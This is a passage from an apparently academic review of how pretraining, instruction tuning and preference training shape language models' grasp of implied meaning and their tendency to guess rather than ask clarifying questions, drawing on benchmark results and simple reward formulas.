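Kwon's probes could detect what a sender wanted from the internal activity of two models trained only to predict text. Later training may therefore do more to change how models act on intentions than to teach models to infer them. Testing this requires looking at what developers ask raters to reward and how models perform before and after each stage of training.

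### What developers ask for

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for using RLHF on general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made it from GPT-3, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted a model that acted on the user's intentions, both explicit (such as following instructions) and implicit (such as being truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful).

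These implicit intentions are standards that OpenAI assumed a reply to any user should meet. They are not implicatures, which depend on a particular remark. The part of the procedure closest to pragmatics was telling the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and ranked replies that they should do their best to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted.

Most of the prompts came from people trying out an earlier version of the model. Some stated the task, such as "Write a story about a wise frog", while others implied it, for example by giving two frog stories and leaving room for a third. The contractors skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, which probably removed some requests that called for a clarifying question. Unclear prompts may still have reached the reinforcement learning stage, which used 31,000 prompts that no contractor had labelled.

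Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors could misread what a user intended. Contractors agreed with one another about which reply was better 73% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often they understood the user's intent, since two people can make the same wrong guess.

Developers now publish much longer accounts of how they want their models to behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI sets defaults that users and developers can often override, and acknowledges that these won't suit everyone. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version says its models work to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, and say OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to follow it more closely.

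Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), goes further beyond the literal request. It defines helpfulness as giving appropriate weight to everyone with a stake in the conversation, including the business that has built a product on the model, and caring about people's deeper interests and intentions. It distinguishes this from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user".

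Written aims like these affect a model only through the examples and rewards that developers derive from them. A rater can easily check whether a summary has two paragraphs, but has to guess whether it serves the user's deeper interests. The aims have become more ambitious since 2022, but that doesn't mean raters have become better at judging whether a reply meets them.

### From comparisons to a reward

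For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Every ranking of K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine replies give 36. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on these pairs by minimising

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the reply the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other reply, and r is the reward model's score. E is an average over the training data, with the pairs from each ranking added together. The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) turns a difference in scores, d, into the probability that a rater prefers the first reply. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

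This formula doesn't include the reasons for a preference. One rater may prefer "It's in your bag" because the user is looking for the phone, and another because the reply sounds confident. Both choices produce the same training pair. The reward model can learn the reasons, if at all, only from patterns across many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were left out of training. The models predicted about 70% of these contractors' choices, compared with 72% for contractors whose rankings were used in training.

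The chat model then trains to get high scores without changing too much. If π₀ is the model before this stage and π is the model during it, training maximises

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

The second term is the penalty for drift, and β sets its strength. The model that would do best on this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). To see why this is the best solution, one can use the second formula to replace r in the first. For each prompt, the objective then becomes

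β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on the new model, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can tell from earlier messages where the user's phone is, and that only three replies to "Have you seen my phone?" are possible. With these invented rewards, the formula gives:

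| Reply | Reward | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I have seen your phone." | 0 | 60% | 38% | 19% |
| "It's in your bag." | 1 | 30% | 52% | 72% |
| "Do you mean your work phone?" | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The model could already write the helpful reply, but training makes it the usual answer instead of an occasional one. With the weaker penalty, the clarifying question becomes slightly rarer even though it scores higher than the literal reply, because the highest-scoring reply takes most of the probability. If β were 0.25, the question's probability would fall to 4%. Reward training can therefore make clarifying questions rarer even when raters don't dislike them.

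Real training only approximates this result. The final InstructGPT models were also trained on text prediction during reinforcement learning, which adds another term to the objective. DPO uses a different method to seek the same kind of optimum.

The formula helps identify which training stage produced a skill. In the ideal case, reward training changes how often a model writes replies it could already produce, and a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero. Better replies after this stage are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to infer something new. That remains possible because a model uses the same parameters for every request, so training on one kind of request can change how it processes others.

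### The reward model as an imagined listener

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, points out that the formula for the trained model resembles an account of how people choose their words. Nguyen's account generalises the rational speech act model. A speaker has no time to consider every possible sentence, so a "base speaker" proposes a few plausible ones, and the speaker then imagines how a listener would take each:

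S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) · L(z | u, c)

The words are u, the intention is z and the context is c. The second factor is the probability that the imagined listener would recover the intention from the words. In RLHF, the model before reward training corresponds to the base speaker, and exp(reward/β) to the listener. Nguyen compares the combination to slow, deliberate thinking. Reinforcement learning then trains a fast system that writes the chosen sentence directly, without comparing alternatives each time.

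Separating how a model proposes replies from how it selects among them helps to diagnose failures. If the model never proposes "It's in your bag", a better reward model cannot select that reply. If the model proposes it but seldom gives it, the problem is in selection. Nguyen describes a test where a person ranks several replies sampled from the model. If the person's favourites are much better than the replies the model normally gives, the model is mainly weak at judging how a listener would react.

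The comparison between a reward model and a model of a listener has limits, two of which Nguyen discusses. A full model of a listener could work out what someone would take any sentence to mean, while a reward model only estimates how well a reply fits the intended purpose. If a summary scores six out of ten, the score doesn't show whether it should be shorter, more accurate or both. A trained chat model may still be able to reason about such things, but it would have to learn this from another source, such as text in which people explain their thinking.

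Reward models also predict a rater's immediate judgement, not what happens when someone acts on the reply. Nguyen gives the example of a recipe that could please a reader but make whoever eats the food ill. Misleading replies can earn high rewards for the same reason.

A more important limit for understanding users is that Nguyen's speaker already has an intention and needs words to convey it, while an assistant usually has to work out the user's intention first. If the raters and the reward model misread an underspecified request in the same way, training will make the chat model better at serving the wrong purpose.

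The formula also fits too many systems to be evidence of theory of mind. A reward for short replies could fill the listener's role as well as a reward for understanding could. Nguyen shows that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if it acts as both speaker and listener. Only experiments can show whether the reward model contains anything like a representation of the user.

### Yes or no: what each stage adds

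In comparisons by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with human feedback, to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt that helped it follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT to a version with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning 73% of the time.

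Contractors whose rankings were not used in training had similar preferences to those whose rankings were. Contractors also found that InstructGPT attempted the wrong task less often than GPT-3 and obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more reliably. It could still give long, hedged answers to simple questions or accept a false assumption in a request.

These results show that training worked as intended, but a rater may prefer a reply for many reasons besides a better grasp of what the user meant. The main experiment by Ruis and colleagues tests implicature more directly. The model is given 600 short exchanges like the one between Alan and Barb and has to decide whether each answer means yes or no.

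For most models, the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a fluent style couldn't raise the score. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, which didn't provide these probabilities, they used the written answer. They averaged the results over six wordings of the prompt. People scored 86.2% on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | Main training after text prediction | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
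|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | 57.7% | 68.7% | – |
| Cohere 52B | None | 58.5% | 65.1% | – |
| Cohere-command 52B | Instruction tuning | 60.2% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised | 72.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised | 70.6% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 71.2% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| ChatGPT | RLHF | 72.1% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |

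Ruis and colleagues concluded that tuning with a different instruction for each example was important for understanding implicature. Models tuned with a single instruction for each dataset did no better than base models. Two of these, Flan-T5 and T0, scored 61% and 56% without examples in the prompt, but both had 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in the table.

The researchers put all six tuned models from the table into one group, which hides an important difference in training. According to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by Scale, a company that supplies training data, text-davinci-002 learned by imitating replies written by people and model replies that people had rated highly, while OpenAI used RLHF for text-davinci-003.

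Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the standard scores. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.6 percentage points higher than text-davinci-002 without examples, which is less than the variation between prompt wordings, and 0.1 points higher with five examples. When the prompt also showed how to reason through an answer, its lead grew to 3.5 points, clearly more than that variation. Reinforcement learning may have helped the newer model use written reasoning, but OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two models, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

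It also doesn't measure the whole effect of human judgement, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from replies that people rated highly, even though it had no reward model. The small differences therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on comparisons added little to this skill, but they don't show how much the earlier ratings contributed.

The two Cohere models make a cleaner comparison because, according to Ruis and colleagues, they differ only in instruction tuning. The tuned model scored less than two points higher without examples, but ten points higher with five examples. The examples probably helped by making the format clear, since the tuned model did just as well when the answers in its examples were random. The five examples showed both models the format, so the ten-point gap suggests that instruction tuning improved more than the ability to answer in the expected form,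 though the base model may have been slower to learn the format.

GPT-4's high score is harder to explain, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size and it differs from the older models in many ways besides reinforcement learning. Its lead over Cohere-command came mostly from implicatures that need little context, such as "Some" as an answer to "You know all these people?" The two models did about equally well on implicatures that depend on the situation, such as refusing a late drink by mentioning an early start, and an unusual request is likely to need this kind of inference.

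### Explaining a choice of words

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares training stages more directly, using open models with a published version from each stage. It also asks for more than a yes-or-no answer. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second playful. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

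GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations, and the researchers kept the 650 that three of them independently approved. Each item counted twice, once for each reply. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations out of ten by comparing them with the references. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, while models also trained with instruction tuning and DPO usually scored 8 or more.

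GPT-4.1 also chose the better of two explanations from different stages of the same model. The percentages show how often it chose the later stage:

| Model | Instruction-tuned over base | DPO over instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 training | 73.7% | 68.0% |
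| Llama 3.1 70B with Tülu 3 training | 61.3% | 90.4% |

The largest OLMo model is an exception to the general improvement. GPT-4.1 preferred the OLMo model's base version to its instruction-tuned one, but strongly preferred the version after DPO to both. The benefit of a training stage therefore depends on the model.

It is less clear what improved. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations against references written by GPT-4o, a model from the same developer. The preference data for these models also came largely from GPT-4o's ratings rather than from people, so DPO could have raised the scores partly by teaching models to explain things the way GPT-4o does. These results are not direct evidence about the effects of training on human preferences.

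Reply style is another problem, because a base model may recognise that the gym remark is a joke but explain it badly or wander off the subject. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce this disadvantage by giving all models a prompt designed to get coherent answers from base models. But a preference-tuned model has still had much more training in writing the clear, complete paragraphs that earn high scores.

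Two trained annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4.1. They rated 50 explanations from each training stage, and their ratings correlated with its scores at about 0.85 for base and instruction-tuned models and 0.65 for models after DPO. This is good evidence that the later explanations were better to read, but it doesn't remove the effect of style, because annotators may also give credit for a well-organised answer.

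GPT-4.1 also gave a reason for preferring each winning explanation. Its most common reason at every stage was that the explanation identified the speaker's underlying goal. After DPO, it more often cited awareness of politeness, social roles and relationships. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO broadens models' pragmatic skills. It could equally mean that DPO teaches models to mention social considerations more often, whether or not they recognized them before.

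Yu and colleagues also ran newer base models on the yes-or-no test by Ruis and colleagues, which largely avoids the problem of style. OLMo 2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion. These scores match or beat what text-davinci-003 scored without examples, even though the OLMo models had no preference training. Qwen3 base models rose from 63.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 69.5% at 4 billion.

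This weakens the conclusion that models need instruction tuning to do well on implicature. In 2022, instruction tuning helped models that otherwise did little better than chance, but better pretraining can now produce much the same result. Some of the improvement may have come from newer models training on the exchanges, which have been public since 2020. Pretraining data can also contain examples of instructions and replies, so "base model" may no longer mean what it meant for GPT-3.

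### Being informative and being kind

Some pragmatic behaviour changes without any improvement in skill. For example, if someone bakes a bad cake and asks what you thought of it, you can be frank, kind or something in between, and the best choice depends on what the baker wants. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how training changes the choice models make.

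They used an extension of the rational speech act model that psychologists had developed for polite speech. It starts with a speaker who values each possible remark u according to

U(u) = φ · ln L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) · E[V(s) | u]

Here s is the speaker's true opinion of the cake, from one to five stars. The first part measures how well the remark would convey that opinion to a literal listener, L₀. The second part is the value, V, of the opinion the listener would infer, and V rises with the number of stars. A speaker with φ = 1 cares only about being informative, and one with φ = 0 cares only about being kind.

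People also care about how they come across, so the full model adds a second speaker, who weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to strike the balance φ. Someone who wants to seem both honest and considerate may call a one-star cake "not amazing". This hints at the bad news while showing that they are trying to be nice. In the original human study, people who wanted to be both informative and kind used more of this indirect language for bad results.

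Language models read similar stories and chose from eight remarks (four descriptions and their negations). Murthy and colleagues then calculated which weights best explained the choices. They followed eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and reinforcement learning). The datasets were UltraFeedback, which contains machine-generated preferences that emphasise following instructions and being truthful, and HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

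The weight the models gave to being informative or kind changed most in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback increased the weight on being informative, and HH-RLHF increased the weight on being kind. Neither dataset made the two starting models, Qwen and Llama, behave alike. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama throughout training, regardless of dataset or method.

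Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its pretraining may matter more than the feedback data or the method. However, both starting models were "Instruct" versions that their developers had already trained as assistants, so some of the lasting difference between them could come from that earlier training rather than from pretraining.

The comparison between human and machine feedback is also limited. The reinforcement learning runs took their rewards from an existing reward model trained on parts of both datasets. Only the two runs that combined HH-RLHF with DPO used people's comparisons directly in the preference stage. The shared reward model may explain why φ ended near 0.7 in all four reinforcement learning runs, while in the DPO runs Qwen came close to 1 and Llama stayed more balanced.

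A prompt can also easily change the balance. Murthy and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with instructions to be informative, to make the listener feel good or to do both. These instructions shifted the models' choices more than the same goals shift people's. Training therefore seems to set a default that users can change by saying what they want. But a user who only hints at wanting encouragement gets the default unless the model picks up the hint.

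The weights show that preference training can change how a model treats people without changing how well it works out what they want. The new balance may suit a baker who needs comfort but not one who plans to sell the cakes. The weights summarise choices in one multiple-choice task, so they don't show that a model imagines a listener.

### What belongs to which stage

Models probably gain most of their ability to work out common implied meanings during pretraining. The best evidence is the newer base models' yes-or-no scores, which fit Kwon's results for base models. More pretraining data also seems to help. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48 for its explanations, while OLMo 2 7B, which is about four times larger but was trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 6.13. The two models differ in other ways too, so the amount of data may not be the only reason.

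Instruction tuning makes this ability easier to use and sometimes appears to add to it. The ten-point difference between the Cohere models is the clearest sign of a real gain, but it comes from a single pair of older models. The OLMo results suggest that instruction tuning adds less on such simple questions when the base model is stronger, and one OLMo model's explanations got worse after tuning.

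Preference optimisation most clearly changes how models reply. They give answers that raters like, explain social situations more fully and balance frankness and kindness differently. The evidence that it improves inference is much weaker. In the closest available comparison of OpenAI models, reinforcement learning barely raised scores on yes-or-no questions unless the models also reasoned in writing. The large gains from DPO come from tests in which style and understanding are hard to separate. None of these studies shows that preference optimisation makes models better at tracking what a user knows or believes.

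The OLMo models would allow a better test. Researchers could run the yes-or-no questions on the base, instruction-tuned and DPO versions of each model, using probabilities instead of written explanations, and add exchanges that depend on what the speaker knows. If DPO raised the explanation scores but left these results unchanged, it would mainly improve how models express inferences they could already make.

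## Guessing what a user wants instead of asking

When a request leaves something out, an assistant can guess the missing part or ask about it. The phone example used invented rewards to show that training can make clarifying questions rarer even when raters don't dislike them. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers have compared how often models and people ask, and examined what happens when a model guesses.

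### Common ground and the cost of a question

People in a conversation rely on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and know they share. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the standard theory of how people build it, which Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in 1991. One person says something, and the other shows that they have understood, for example with "uh-huh" or a relevant next remark. They move on once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The threshold is higher when they are discussing a dose of medicine than when they are discussing a shopping list.

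The theory also holds that people try to keep their combined effort low. Composing a perfect message often takes more work than sending a rough one and letting the other person ask questions. In experiments by Fussell and Krauss, speakers often began with a minimal description and relied on feedback to repair it. A short, vague request is therefore a sensible way to start if the other person will ask when necessary. If an assistant never asks, the user has to foresee every misunderstanding or fix it afterwards.

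Questions also cost the user something. Suppose a user attaches two reports and writes, "Summarise the report." Let p be the probability that the assistant would guess the right one, c the cost to the user of answering a question, and k the cost of correcting a wrong guess, including the time spent reading the wrong summary. A guess costs the user k only when it is wrong, so asking is better when

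c < (1 − p) · k

If the assistant is 80% sure what the user wants, asking is worthwhile only if correcting a wrong guess would be more than five times as much trouble as answering the question. A wrong summary of a short report might not be that much trouble, but an email to the wrong client would be. This simple calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake and that one correction fixes it.

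Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a more general rule. In simplified form, the assistant should ask when

E[V(b′)] − C > V(b)

Here b is the assistant's current belief about what the user wants, and b′ is its belief after hearing the answer. V is the expected value of acting on a belief, allowing for later corrections, and C is the burden on the user of reading and answering the question. E averages over the answers the user might give. A question is valuable only if its answer could improve what the assistant does. If a user has two phones and both are in the bag, asking which one they mean would reduce the assistant's uncertainty but wouldn't improve its response.

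Weighing questions this way predates chat models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who recommended using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering the burden it imposes.

### Replaying human conversations with a model

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people on three kinds of grounding act:

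- Clarifying questions check what someone meant. When a student says she is like the president of her class, the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- Follow-up questions ask for more about something the listener has understood, such as "Are you happy about the new position?"
- Acknowledgements do nothing except show understanding, as in "I see."

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three datasets, in which one person offered emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. For each of this person's messages, they gave GPT-3.5 the original conversation up to that point and a short instruction about its role, and had it write its own version. They checked GPT-4's labels against their own, then used GPT-4 to label the grounding acts.

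The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Asking for donations | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The gap varied a lot, and in English lessons the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did. The researchers also read 160 cases in which a person used a grounding act and the model didn't. In 44% of them, the model failed to show empathy by acknowledging what someone said, while only 17% involved a missing clarifying question. The gap therefore has more to do with warmth and keeping a conversation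 going than with checking what someone means.

Asking as often as people do is not much use if the questions come in the wrong places. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model and the person agreed on whether to use an act at a given point, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions, 0.11 for acknowledgements and 0.002 for clarifying questions. People agreed with one another only moderately, at just under 0.4 in the emotional support conversations, so a model's question that doesn't match the human's choice may still be a good one.

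Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to see which stage of training was responsible. They saved ten versions during instruction tuning and found no sign that this stage affected agreement with people. They then trained the model with DPO on the machine-generated preferences in UltraFeedback, and agreement fell for all three acts as this training continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

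Falling agreement doesn't always mean fewer grounding acts. After DPO, the model asked fewer follow-up questions than the instruction-tuned version (16% of messages, down from 20%), but it acknowledged more often (19%, up from 12%). Both versions asked clarifying questions in less than 1% of messages. The Mistral experiment is good evidence that DPO moved the model's choices away from people's, but it provides little evidence about clarifying questions.

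Models trained on real human feedback changed similarly. The researchers tested Llama 7B models that another team had trained on three sets of human preferences. DPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by 12.1% on average and agreement with people by 42.5%. PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, lowered them by 7.0% and 39.0%.

Models may guess instead of asking partly because of the preference data used to train them. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These figures include every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like to know more?", so they can't show how the judge rated clarifying questions.

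Telling a model to ask more did not solve the problem. With a prompt that encouraged all three acts, GPT-3.5 put follow-up questions in 42.3% of its emotional support messages, 1.5 times the rate for people. Its agreement with people on where to ask them improved from 0.12 to 0.26, still below the 0.36 between people. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2% of messages, but agreement on where to ask them was slightly worse than chance.

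### How a modest preference nearly eliminates questions

The formula for the ideal result of reward training shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a model responds to a certain vague request by asking a question 20% of the time and guessing 80% of the time. If a guess earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, the odds of guessing rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4:

P(ask) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 · e²) ≈ 0.03

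After training, the model asks about 3% of the time, even though raters prefer the question in 27% of comparisons when the guess scores one point higher. The model would ask 8% of the time with a stronger penalty for drift (β = 1), and less than 1% of the time with a weaker one (β = 0.25).

Raters may prefer a guess to a clarifying question even when the question would have served the user better. They usually see the question without the improved answer it would lead to, while the guess already offers something useful. If the guess matches the rater's reading of the request, the question looks unnecessary. One training method, from *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), therefore has judges compare replies only after a simulated user has answered the question.

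Reward training could also make a model ask more. If the question earned one point more than the guess on requests that need clarification, the same model would ask 65% of the time on them. The reward model would have to distinguish these requests from ones that are already clear enough. If it has learned only that answers are usually better than questions, it will discourage useful questions as well as pointless ones.

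### Misunderstandings in real conversations

The 2023 experiment had a model play roles such as a therapist, which is not how most people use an assistant. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied logs of people using OpenAI models, taken from the public dataset WildChat and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

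Clarifications made up 6% of users' turns and 2% of the models' turns. Users also made follow-up requests almost sixteen times as often as the models did. But a low rate of clarification is not a fault in itself, because users and assistants have different jobs, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns.

More worryingly, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with a human assistant. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long reply can cover several interpretations without a clarifying question, but the user then has to find the relevant part. These comparisons are rough because the tasks in the datasets differ.

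Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a user had to correct, reword or restart a request was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after the user had already done so. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard for the model throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues used WildChat to build a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages. Some call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up and some for neither. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the messages that called for neither but only 2% of the rest, as one would expect from models that hardly ever ask.

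The right answers in RIFTS are debatable because they depend on how users continued the original conversations, and a different first reply might have led to a different reaction. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a message that needs clarification, but many people would be satisfied with an ordinary answer.

### Research agents that answer a different question

A wrong guess is worse when the assistant does a lot of work before the user sees anything. Wen, Dong and colleagues tested this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports.

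Wen and colleagues first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 cases, the final version of a query contained information that the first version lacked. Of these first versions, 45% lacked limits such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked precise terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks. A Gemini model scored each report by how well it met the need expressed in the complete query.

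DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small open models trained for research. GPT-5.4 used the same tools as DR Tulu. The last three columns show what the agents did when a query lacked every kind of detail.

| Agent and benchmark | Fit to need, complete query | Fit to need, vague query | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
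| GPT-5.4, ScholarQA | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi, ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi, ScholarQA | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
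| Tongyi, DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The citations were not significantly worse with vague queries. When queries were complete, 71% of the documents GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims, compared with 69% when they were vague. DR Tulu's share stayed at about 50%. Tongyi was left out because it doesn't give explicit citations.

One query was about using an inhaled drug to manage bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the query didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A user could easily take good citations as a sign that the report answers their question.

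The agents could not have inferred the tonsil operation from the vague query, however well they reasoned about the user. The lower scores therefore show how much the missing details matter and are weaker evidence that the agents reason badly about intentions. Some of GPT-5.4's drop may also come from runs in which it asked a question instead of giving an answer that could be scored.

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often as the gaps in the request got worse. On ResearchQA, it never asked when only preferences were missing, but it asked 1.7% of the time when the limits were missing and 18.1% of the time when all the details were missing. The two specialised agents seldom asked in any condition. DR Tulu's public version doesn't support further messages, so a user couldn't answer if it asked a question.

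"Did not notice" means that neither the agent's reasoning nor its report mentioned a gap, though the model may still have had some internal sign of one. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions, perhaps because agents state assumptions mainly when a query is seriously ambiguous. A user who sees the assumption at least knows what to correct.

### Users who change their minds and lose patience

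In these tests, the user has one fixed need and the agent could in principle ask any number of questions about it. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift-Bench++, which drops both assumptions. It covers online shopping and customer service for a shop and an airline, with language models playing the users.

Each user begins with a flawed request, which may leave out a requirement, give a wrong value, rest on a false assumption or be unclear. The user also has limited patience. Every question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. Once too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. Users can change their minds without saying so, and sometimes a question from the agent prompts the change.

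The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the task correctly. The best method differed between the three settings.

| Approach | Online shopping | Shop customer service | Airline customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| A plain asking strategy | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best method tested | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

Asking helped most in customer service, where a misunderstanding can lead the agent to change an order or a booking. It was especially useful when users changed their minds. In those cases, the agent in the shop's customer service succeeded 33% of the time without asking and 62% with the best method.

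Asking bad questions can be worse than asking none. One method that kept a graph of the user's likely wishes completed only 45.6% of the shopping tasks, fewer than the agent that never asked. Even with the other methods, more than half of the questions in these tasks missed the requirements the user had yet to reveal, and so used up the user's patience for little or no benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a real, unnamed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% involved a mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had conveyed, so the problem is common in practice. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. However, the researchers chose the benchmark's patience limits themselves, so we can't infer from its success rates how many questions real users would tolerate.

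### Inference, incentive or judgement

A model might fail to ask because it doesn't infer that anything is missing, because training rewarded it for answering, or because it can't judge when a question would help. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) mention limited theory of mind as a possible cause, which would make the failure to ask partly a failure of inference.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten models notice ambiguity in factual questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Most of them recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their replies.

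This resembles the gap in SimpleToM between identifying what Mary believes and predicting what she will do. This result probably overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged them from asking questions. Still, if a model can identify an ambiguity when asked but almost never mentions it otherwise, its difficulty is not only in inferring what the user means.

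Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training, although they didn't compare models before and after it. The best evidence for their explanation comes from the 2023 experiments, where preference optimisation reduced small models' agreement with people and instruction tuning had no detectable effect. Outside researchers can't run that comparison on GPT-5.4. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which agents also tended to make up missing details for a tool instead of asking for them.

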